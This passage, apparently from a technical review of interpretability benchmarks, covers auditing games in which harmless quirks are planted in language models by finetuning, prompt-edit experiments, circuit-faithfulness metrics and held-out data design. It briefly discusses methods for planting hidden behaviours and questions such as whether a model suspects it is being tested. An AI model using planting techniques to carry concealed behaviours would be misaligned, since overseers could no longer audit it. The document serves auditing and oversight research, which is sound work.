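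- Earlier research on this target had shown which layer to read. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the idea of reward-model bias. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know where to look.
- Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted an existing grader to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. They checked it against 22 reports that they had graded by hand, then froze it. The change was reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence that an NLA provides.

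### How planting can give the answer away

A tool may find a planted quirk only because the planting left traces that a naturally acquired behaviour would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show how readable these traces can be. They compare a model before and after finetuning, the additional training that plants the quirk, by running both versions on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text. For each of the first five token positions j, they average the difference between the two versions' middle-layer activations:

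δ̄_j = mean(h_j after finetuning − h_j before finetuning)

One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. Decoding its average difference into words gave a list that included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When a multiple of the difference was added to the model's activations as it wrote a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the joke began with a "cozy cat coffee".

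Minder and colleagues gave these readings to an agent and graded its description of the finetuning from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had the general idea. Across 33 finetuned models, an agent that had the readings and could send each model five prompts scored at least 2 on 91% of the models. An agent without the readings did so on only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

They suspect overfitting, because if every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing baking whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tested got worse at predicting their finetuning data, and two got better at predicting unrelated text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

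This is a serious problem for auditing games, because an investigator can win by spotting an out-of-place topic without learning anything about how the quirk works. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data. Even one unrelated example for every ten about the quirk weakened the traces substantially, though one model then learned the planted facts less well.

### Legibility depends on the training recipe

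Mixing in unrelated data is not a dependable fix. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in two language models of about a billion parameters each: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

Szablewski and colleagues used seven training recipes. In six, they finetuned a finished model on transcripts, documents or preference pairs (a better and a worse answer to the same prompt), with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. In the seventh, they altered some of the preference data from the model's original training, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else at that stage. A quirk that shows up more often is easier to find, so they adjusted the training until nearly all the models given the same quirk showed it about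 equally often.

They also made copies by distillation, in which a clean model of the other type learns from the quirky model's answers. An investigator then tried to name each quirk from the output of an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Investigator's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over recipes | 41.1% |
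| Altered original preference data | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a model trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a model trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

Unrelated data lowered accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The source of the training data mattered even when the quirk and recipe stayed the same. For example, synthetic data about submarines generally produced less legible models than data from existing datasets. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so these gaps are unlikely to be noise from training. But the ranking of recipes often changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model.

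The models were small and the quirks harmless, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger systems. A model that is hard to read isn't necessarily realistic, either. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which way of planting best matches the difficulty of auditing future models. Until someone does, a benchmark should vary several things:

- the training method, including distillation and, where the original data are public, changes to the ordinary training data;
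- the source of the training data, and how much unrelated material it contains;
- the base model;
- whether the investigator can compare the target with a version from before the planting. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results with such a comparison, but many real models have no natural reference version.

The benchmark should also make the quirk appear equally often across recipes, which AuditBench does not do. Its models trained on documents may be easier to audit partly because they show their quirks more often. Builders should check whether ordinary outputs already reveal the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues excluded the submarine models trained on documents because an investigator could often guess the quirk from their answers alone. Builders should also report results separately for each recipe, because an average can hide that a tool helps on one kind of target and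 hurts on another.

### Prompt edits on unmodified models

Another way to avoid the traces of planting is to start from odd things that unmodified models already do, as *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) does. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. Gemma usually claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although the real range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were renamed a and b. This shows, without any knowledge of Gemma's circuits, that the misleading names caused most of the errors.

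Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), automates such experiments:

1. Sample 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a language model flag unexpected behaviour and write a yes/no question that detects it in a response.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, sample new responses each time and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
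4. Have a judge check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation, and keep only the investigations that score well.

The agent's explanation may still be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as the answer instead. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out everything in between. The false claims are plausible, since each comes from an edit the agent thought worth trying.

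They then removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, or effects that didn't reproduce. This filtering and some balancing of true and false claims left 1,294 of Gemma's 4,433 claims. A full run costs about $3,300 in fees for the investigating model.

To test interpretability tools, Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. One version of the agent saw nothing else, while the others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the tools helped. On Gemma, with different numbers of calls and token positions, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The result was the same with a second target model and with agents built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Having another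 model spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool did not help either.

### What the missing uplift means

The tools influenced the agent's predictions. In the randomNum case, the NLA's output described the model as probably generating an integer "between min and max", which helped the agent identify the names as the cause. In other cases, the output misled the agent or left out information it needed. The outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Among claims whose edit changed the behaviour, only 0.6% had an NLA output that explicitly stated a cause.

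This probably explains much of the contrast with auditing games. In a model with a planted quirk, a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt is a strong clue. But in an unmodified model, the cause is often already visible in the prompt, and the hard part is working out whether it matters. Success on planted quirks is therefore poor evidence that a tool can explain natural behaviour.

Activations may still contain useful information that current tools miss, or finding it may require looking at weights and circuits. Nobody knows how much better the predictions could have been, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models on the results of many such experiments. These models roughly matched Opus at predicting their own behaviour but did not clearly beat it, which could mean that a careful reader of the conversation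 can already predict almost as well as possible.

The benchmark also leaves out the questions people most want these tools to answer, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. In a shorter post with the same title, Karvonen and colleagues note that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simpler than those developers investigate before releasing a model. They still think the result should lower confidence in causal claims about the harder cases. Saying that a model "viewed" a forbidden action as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it not viewed the action that way, which is a counterfactual claim. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive unless an experiment supports them.

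Karvonen and colleagues found that two Claude models could often guess the causes of four strange behaviours from descriptions of the behaviours alone. In each case, published after the models were trained, an NLA had pointed to the cause. For every behaviour, each model included the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This weakens the defence that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for researchers to test by other means. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and could have given hints without meaning to.

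CHIVE provides no evidence about tools that change activations, such as steering and activation patching. Its agents could only read activations, because an agent able to change them could approximate the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

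## Scoring by intervention when the true mechanism is unknown

Planted behaviours and prompt edits cannot test a circuit claim, so for ordinary language models researchers usually measure faithfulness. They ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and see how much of the behaviour remains, which does not require knowing the true mechanism. But the score depends on how they measure the behaviour and what they replace the ablated parts with, and the worse of two circuits can score higher.

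### Faithfulness as a curve

MIB measures behaviour with logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Every prompt has a counterfactual partner, a similar prompt that usually has a different right answer. For the sentence that should end in "Mary", the partner might be one that should end in "John". Let m be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C in the full model N as

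f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with every component ablated. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and −4 for the empty circuit, whose components all take their values from the "John" sentence. A circuit with m = 2 then has f = (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. An f of 0 means the circuit has the same m as the empty circuit, and an f of 1 means it prefers "Mary" exactly as strongly as the full model does. Values above 1 are possible because a circuit may leave out components that push towards the wrong answer.

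The counterfactual prompt paired with each original prompt helps define the task. If it replaced one name with a random name, the circuit would only have to rank the right name above a random one, which is a different task. MIB therefore fixes the counterfactual for every prompt.

Researchers have used faithfulness for two different purposes. Some want the components that help the model do the task, while others want every component that affects the task, including the harmful ones. Mueller and colleagues give each purpose its own score. Both use a series of circuits C_k, where k is the share of the model's edges that the circuit keeps:

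- CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk. Higher is better.
- CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

The two scores can rank methods in opposite orders. Take two invented methods, measured at three circuit sizes:

| Share of edges kept | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f for method A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| f for method B | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

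Joining the points with straight lines gives the area between 0.1 and 1. A's CPR is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775, and B's is 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.07, so B scores better. A's CMD is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, and B's is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.17, so A scores better. B's small circuits do the task better than the full model, so they are useful for finding helpful components but are a poor account of what the model does.

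Averaging over circuit sizes avoids having to pick a threshold, but it gives small circuits very little weight. MIB measures f at ten sizes, and seven of them keep 10% of the edges or fewer, yet this range contributes only a tenth of the area. A method that matches the model from 1% of the edges onwards would score only about 0.09 better in CMD than one that recovers nothing until 10%. Anyone who wants a circuit small enough to study needs the curve as well as the total.

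### What MIB found about circuits

The four tasks are the Mary-and-John task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the prompt, and school science questions. The table gives CMD for some of the methods Mueller and colleagues compared. The last column gives AUROC (higher is better) on MIB's one network with a known circuit.

| Method | GPT-2 small, Mary and John | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Mary and John | Llama 3.1 8B, harder science questions | Known circuit (AUROC) |
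|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edge scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG on inputs did best on average over both scores and all tasks, though several other methods came close. Node methods did badly, at least partly because MIB measures circuit size by counting each included node as all its outgoing edges, so node circuits can't be as sparse as edge circuits.

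Exact edge patching did much worse than EAP on Qwen, which is surprising because exact patching measures the effect of each edge, whereas EAP only estimates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it is slow and they could run it on fewer examples. It also patches one edge at a time, and the effect of removing many edges together may be quite different from the sum of their separate effects.

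The last column gives reason to doubt CMD as a substitute for ground truth. Information flow routes, which link two components when the output of one resembles the input of the other, did about as well as EAP-IG on the known circuit but barely beat random scores on Qwen. Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 but ranked the known edges worse than chance. These are different networks, and only one has a known circuit, so the comparison can't show which score is at fault. It does show that a good CMD on one network is weak evidence that a method will recover the true edges in another.

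A later competition, covered in Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, added eight circuit methods from three teams. The best method depended on the score. Philipp Mondorf and colleagues averaged the edge scores of four existing methods and generally had the best CPR. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues recalculated edge scores on resampled training data, dropped edges whose effect kept changing sign, and had especially good CMD. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, the averaging method scored 2.43 on CPR and 0.03 on CMD. These two scores can't come from the same circuits, because if f averages 2.43, its distance from 1 must average at least 1.43. A method's name in the two rankings may therefore refer to two different sets of circuits.

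### Locating a variable inside an activation

MIB's second track tests representation claims. Someone proposes that the model computes a certain variable, and the method has to find where an activation vector stores it. For example, when the model adds two numbers, the variable might be the carried 1, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If the method has found the right directions, copying the values along them from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer, counting only prompts that the model normally gets right.

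Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions. It starts with random directions at right angles to each other and adjusts them by gradient descent until swaps along them have the predicted effect as often as possible. The other methods in the table start from existing units and learn which of them to swap. These units are either the plain dimensions of the vector, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons, or the latents of a public SAE. The scores are percentages averaged over layers:

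| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice, Gemma 2 2B | 79 | 56 | 48 |
| Letter of the right choice, Gemma 2 2B | 95 | 89 | 76 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 63 | 64 |
| Country of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 57 | 50 | 48 |
| Carried 1, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 |

DAS has an advantage because it trains its directions on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. The comparison between neurons and SAE latents is fairer, since the same procedure selected both. The SAEs almost never helped, beating neurons by only one point on the continent of a city. This is strong evidence against using these SAEs to locate a variable that the researcher can already name, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they help discover variables that nobody has thought of.

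Averaging over layers also matters. In Gemma, swapping the entire activation vector at the best layer moved the letter of the right choice 100% of the time. DAS and neurons also reached 100% at their best layers, so a table of best layers would not have separated the three methods. Swapping the entire vector does not localise anything precisely, and it averaged only 62% over all layers.

Low scores are ambiguous too. Gemma's results on the carried 1 in addition were no better than chance. The methods may have missed the variable, or Gemma may add numbers without using such a variable, in which case no method could find it. A benchmark builder who invents a variable should not treat a low score as the method's failure until some method has found that variable.

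High scores can also mislead. In the competition, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues added non-linear steps to the training of DAS and raised the score for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough non-linear method can find almost any variable, including ones that the model doesn't contain, because the method itself can learn to compute the variable. A simpler version with far less capacity did equally well on most variables, which is mildly reassuring, but Arad and colleagues still ask for more controls before anyone concludes that the model uses what these methods found.

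### What replaces the ablated parts

Suppose a component outside the circuit outputs a number between 4 and 6, depending on the prompt, and a component inside the circuit reads it. An experimenter can replace the number in three common ways:

- Resampling ablation uses its value on another prompt, perhaps 4.3. MIB's counterfactual ablation is a version of this with a fixed partner.
- Mean ablation uses its average over many prompts, about 5.
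- Zero ablation uses 0, a value that the component never produces.

Mueller and colleagues prefer resampling because it uses values the model actually produces. But a value that is natural on one prompt may be misleading on another, and the part of the circuit that reads it will then compute something it normally wouldn't.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, warned early that such choices make published scores hard to compare. Besides the replacement value, an experimenter must choose the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes or edges, which token positions to change, whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. Every study they compared differed from every other in at least one of these choices, so the same faithfulness score in two papers may come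 from different experiments.

The choice of ablation can also determine which method wins a benchmark. On GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched for edges with counterfactual ablation and 0.29 when it used mean ablation (lower is better). MIB scores all circuits with counterfactual ablation, so the first version was scored with the same ablation it had used in its search. On the known circuit, the version with mean ablation did slightly better, 0.78 to 0.73.

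### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

If all ablations ranked circuits in the same order, the choice would matter less. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits of the same size. They compare two quantities:

- F, the validation faithfulness, is minus the average KL divergence between the output probabilities of the circuit and those of the full model. KL divergence is 0 when the two match and grows as they move apart, so a higher F is better.
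- Q, the held-out agreement, is the share of new prompts on which the circuit's top answer is the same as the full model's, even when the model is wrong.

Faithfulness (F) misranks a pair of circuits if the one with the higher Q has the lower F. Q always uses resampling ablation, while F may use resampling, mean or zero ablation. F and Q are each computed from 100 prompts. For resampling, the replacement values for each prompt come from three different donor prompts.

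In the first experiment, which used no search method, Geng and colleagues took published circuits for four tasks in ordinary language models and known circuits from ten InterpBench networks. They replaced between one component and 75% of the components in each circuit with the same number from outside it. With resampling, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the four tasks in ordinary language models.

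The misranking rates rose sharply with other ablations. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small has to complete a year so that it is later than the year in the prompt. F misranked 4.4% of pairs on this task with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation. With zero ablation, then, F was no better than picking between the circuits at random, which would misrank about half the pairs. In the pairs it misranked, the circuit it scored higher did worse on held-out prompts by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

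Zero ablation sometimes ranks circuits more accurately than mean ablation. When one member of each pair was the published Mary-and-John circuit, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation only 3.9%. Misranking can also occur when the true mechanism is known. In one InterpBench network, F with zero ablation misranked 71.7% of the pairs that included the known circuit, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were on average 61 points worse.

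Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits that came from the same method. The table shows how often F misranked these pairs on the four ordinary tasks:

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| SP on edges | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

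Even with the same ablation for F and Q, F ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. A better search algorithm can't fix this, since the better circuit was already among the candidates. Changing the formula doesn't help much either. Across the four methods, the misranking rate with resampling was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for a difference in logits and 17.6% for a difference in probabilities. Sometimes all three formulas ranked the worse circuit higher.

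### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Ablation is meant to isolate the circuit, but it also changes the inputs to the circuit's own components. One circuit may do well because it is robust to the changed inputs, while one closer to the model's normal computation may fail.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs that differed in Q by at least half a point and were also misranked on held-out prompts. They left both circuits unchanged but restored some of the signals outside them to their values in the full model on the same prompt. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random sets of signals on the validation prompts, then checked the successful ones on the held-out prompts. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one set reversed the wrong preference on both the validation and held-out prompts.

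This is good evidence that the replaced signals can cause the wrong ranking, because nothing else changed. But we can't take 96% as an estimate of how often they do, because the search had many chances to succeed, and some sets restored 80% of the groups of signals that it could restore, which brings each circuit much closer to the full model. The smaller repairs are more convincing. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, and the first successful set typically affected the inputs of a single component. To judge how specific the repair is, we would also want to know how often the same search makes correct rankings wrong.

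### How much to trust the held-out measure

Q is a useful check but not ground truth, because it also uses resampling and so has its own version of the problem it is supposed to detect. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling rank the circuits differently, but not that resampling ranks them correctly.

The known circuits support Q less than they seem to. They match their networks on 97% to 100% of answers, but InterpBench's networks were trained to keep the right answer when components outside the circuit take values from other inputs, which is very nearly what Q measures. In one of these networks, the known circuit agreed with the network 97.3% of the time, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size averaged 99.8%, so choosing by Q would have meant rejecting the known circuit. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers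 without recovering its mechanism, and claim only that F fails relative to behaviour.

Many of the reversals are also small. Among the edited circuits for the four ordinary tasks, half of the reversals with resampling involved a loss of 1 point of Q or less. With 100 prompts and three donors, 1 point is three answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt, so some of these reversals could be noise. Only 333 of 2,879 (12%) involved a loss of at least 5 points, compared with 65% with zero ablation. Among the circuits found by search, the average losses with resampling were also only 1 to 2 points.

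There is therefore strong evidence against ranking circuits by zero ablation alone, and weaker evidence against using resampling. A benchmark builder can treat small differences in faithfulness as ties, rank the circuits again with a second kind of ablation, and report held-out agreement separately. If the two rankings differ, the results don't show which method is better.

### Tests that faithfulness leaves out

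Even a perfect measurement of faithfulness would support only part of a claim about a circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) state the requirements as hypotheses that an experiment can reject: the circuit should perform as well as the full model (preservation), the model should fail at the task without it (localisation), and no edge should be redundant (minimality). They apply strict tests of these hypotheses to published circuits, as well as flexible tests that measure how close a circuit comes to the ideal. The induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, passes two of the three strict tests. The Docstring circuit, which completes the documentation of a Python function, passes the minimality test. A circuit can pass this test and still be a poor substitute for the model, because the test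 doesn't check whether important edges are missing. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, the published Docstring circuit gave the same answer as the full model only 34% of the time.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, add two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that largely the same components matter on different examples of a task. It should also be specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit would. They tested both requirements on six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of the examples.

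Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were consistent across a task's examples but not specific to the task. With EAP-IG scores, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single example, but removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. With single MLP neurons as the units, that difference rose to 29.4 points but median coverage fell to 3.9%, so the circuits were specific but not consistent. SAE latents, tested only on Gemma 2 2B, gave similar results to neurons.

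Circuits made of large units share many of their parts. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. These probably do general work that most tasks depend on. Comparing a circuit with random components would not reveal this, since shared MLPs matter far more than random components do. A benchmark for finding the mechanism of addition therefore also needs the circuit of an unrelated task as a control.

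Low specificity limits what a circuit explains, but the circuit can still be correct, because a model may use the same parts for many tasks. Li and Subramani also point out that editing a shared component to change one behaviour may affect many others.

Some models have components specific to combined tasks. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to write steps of formal proofs, some using one logical rule and others combining several. From the circuit for each combined task, they removed the components that did not appear in the circuits for its separate rules. In a model with 75% of its weights held at zero, accuracy on the combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. These components therefore matter much more for some combinations than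 for others.

### Comparing two circuits

Researchers often also ask whether two models, or two methods, have produced the same circuit. They usually measure this with the Jaccard index, the number of components that the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of ten components each that share eight have a Jaccard index of 8/12, or about 0.67.

The choice of method can affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed backwards through the network. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Someone who used one method to study addition and another to study science questions could mistake a difference between methods for a difference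 between mechanisms.

The way code breaks ties can have an even larger effect. Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model and in the one with 75% of its weights set to zero. Many heads had exactly the same score, and the code broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, so it tended to choose the same heads in both models. The resulting overlap was 0.666, which could be mistaken for good evidence of a shared circuit. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. A separate analysis without ties gave 0.006, about what two random lists would share.

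Agreement between repeated runs can mislead for a similar reason. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from the same model twice and compared groups of connections, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, but random circuits of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu recommend that papers state the kind of graph extracted, the threshold, the rule for ties, the level at which circuits are compared and the overlap expected by chance.

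## What to hold out and how to keep it unseen

A meaningless latent can match a concept by chance, and the more latents a researcher searches, the more convincing the best match looks. Testing the match on fresh, held-out data exposes this error. Whether the test also exposes other problems depends on what the researcher holds out.

### Choosing and scoring on the same data

Suppose an SAE has 16,000 latents and none of them means anything. A researcher has 100 passages, half of them about cooking, and looks for the latent whose activation correlates best with the label "cooking". Each latent's correlation is 0 on average but varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, where n is the number of passages. With 100 passages, that is 0.1, so a single latent would rarely reach 0.3.

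The researcher, however, takes the best of 16,000. For N independent values from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the expected maximum is approximately

E[max] ≈ σ × (√(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ) / (2√(2 ln N)))

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. For N = 16,000, the first term is 4.40 and the second is 0.41, which leaves 3.99. Multiplied by 0.1, this gives a correlation of about 0.4 for the best latent. An ordinary significance test, which assumes that the researcher tried only one latent, would put the odds of such a correlation arising by chance at about 1 in 25,000. On 100 fresh passages, the expected correlation is 0, and the measured one will probably lie between −0.2 and 0.2.

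Adding passages helps much more than reducing the number of latents. With 1,000 passages, the best of the 16,000 latents would reach only about 0.13, while a million latents and 100 passages would give nearly 0.5. The formula is only a guide, because real latents are not independent and many fire on just one or two passages. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search gives a better estimate for a particular SAE.

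Anyone who picks a latent, layer, threshold or SAE by its score on a dataset and then reports that score is making this error, even if the search was much smaller.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's activations, on 113 yes/no datasets. Some probes used the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B, and others used latents from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For each dataset, they picked the probe with the best AUROC on validation data and reported its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with only the probes on raw activations and once with the SAE probes added.

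Kantamneni and colleagues picked the probe with the highest validation score for each dataset. An SAE probe was picked for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test score. That couldn't have happened if they had picked probes by test score, because adding candidates can never lower the best score. They did use test scores earlier to decide which public SAEs to study, but that should have favoured the SAEs, so it doesn't weaken the negative result.

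### Seven things to hold out

New prompts are the easiest thing to hold out, but they provide the weakest test. The table lists tests roughly from weakest to strongest, and the false claim in each row could pass the test in the row above.

| Held out | False claim that the test can expose |
|---|---|
| Prompts | "This latent detects cooking", when it matched the label by luck |
| Vocabulary and templates | "These heads find the right name", when they do so only for the names and sentence patterns used in the search |
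| Input distribution | "This latent represents living rooms", when it fires only on the English phrase |
| Task | "This method finds circuits", when its settings happen to suit the Mary-and-John task |
| Type of intervention | "Nothing outside this circuit matters", when that is true only for the replacement values used in the search |
| Training seed | "Training on these data produces this circuit", when it appeared in only one training run |
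| Model | "Language models add numbers this way", when only one family of models does |

The rows a benchmark needs depend on the claim. The last two are necessary for recommending a method to others, but not for auditing a single model. The row on interventions is easy to overlook, but Geng and colleagues found far more misranked circuits when they switched from resampling to zero ablation.

The last two rows also change what the researcher tests. A latent belongs to one SAE and a circuit to one trained network, so the researcher can't simply carry either over to another model. They have to repeat the search there and compare the results.

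A stronger test doesn't replace the weaker ones, because testing a method on a new model with the old prompts doesn't show whether it works on new prompts. Stability across seeds doesn't guarantee transfer to new inputs either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether a question can be answered from the information given. Probes trained with different seeds pointed in very similar directions but still did badly on one of the other datasets.

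### How MIB splits its data

Mueller and colleagues give most MIB tasks four sets of prompts. Developers use the training set to find circuits or variables, the validation set to tune their methods and the public test set to check progress. The official ranking is based on a private test set that developers never see. They upload their circuits or variables for scoring.

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
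|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 4,920 | 4,920 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 2,484 | 2,484 |
| Multiple choice | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Science, easier | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| Science, harder | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

The Mary-and-John task has the most careful split. Mueller and colleagues collected 43 sentence templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places, and divided them into four non-overlapping groups, one for each set. The private set therefore has its own vocabulary and templates as well as its own prompts. A circuit that relies on the word "store" or on a particular sentence pattern would lose that advantage on the private set.

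The other private sets are less well protected. The arithmetic questions all come from one pool of number pairs and six templates, so the private ones probably only combine these in new ways. The science questions come from a dataset that has been public since 2018. MIB's four sets together contain about as many questions as that dataset, so a developer could probably recover the private questions by removing the public ones from it. For the task about cities and their countries, Arad and colleagues list a single test set of 1,000 items instead of a public and a private one. The largest gains in locating variables in the 2025 competition came from that task.

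Comparing public and private scores shows whether the split matters. On the Mary-and-John task in Qwen, Mueller and colleagues report a CPR (higher is better) of 1.91 for EAP-IG on inputs and 1.58 for a version that interpolates between activations instead. On the private sentences, both scored 1.63. For the carried 1 in Llama, DAS and neurons tied in the original results, but DAS led by 7 points in the competition's tables. Most rankings changed less than this. The tables give no error bars, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from new material rather than chance.

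Mueller and colleagues also tried to hold out tasks when they built MIB. They included the Mary-and-John and arithmetic tasks because researchers had studied them extensively, but they also wanted less-studied tasks, so they added multiple-choice and science questions. They were concerned that years of work on the same few tasks could produce methods that do well only on those tasks.

A result from the competition supports this concern. The edge-selection method of Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had a CMD (lower is better) within 0.01 of EAP-IG's on eight combinations of task and model. On the ninth, multiple choice in Llama, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. The method did well on multiple choice in two smaller models and on a different task in Llama, so only the combination of multiple choice and Llama exposed the problem. However, a task is no longer unstudied once developers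 start tuning their methods on it, and these tasks have been on a public leaderboard since 2025.

### How repeated submissions wear out a test set

A private test set can lose its value even if nobody sees the prompts. Each benchmark score reveals a little about the set, and a developer can use that to choose what to submit next. For example, a team could make small random changes to its edge scores, submit each version and keep the changes that raised the benchmark score. After enough rounds, the team would be fitting its circuit to the private prompts.

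This can happen even if every team is honest. Suppose 20 teams submit methods that would each succeed on 80% of all possible multiple-choice questions. With 50 private questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. If the teams' luck were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 90% on average. Since all the teams face the same 50 questions, their luck is partly shared, so the winner's score would exceed 80% by less. It would still tend to be too high, for the same reason as the best latent's correlation. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.4 points.

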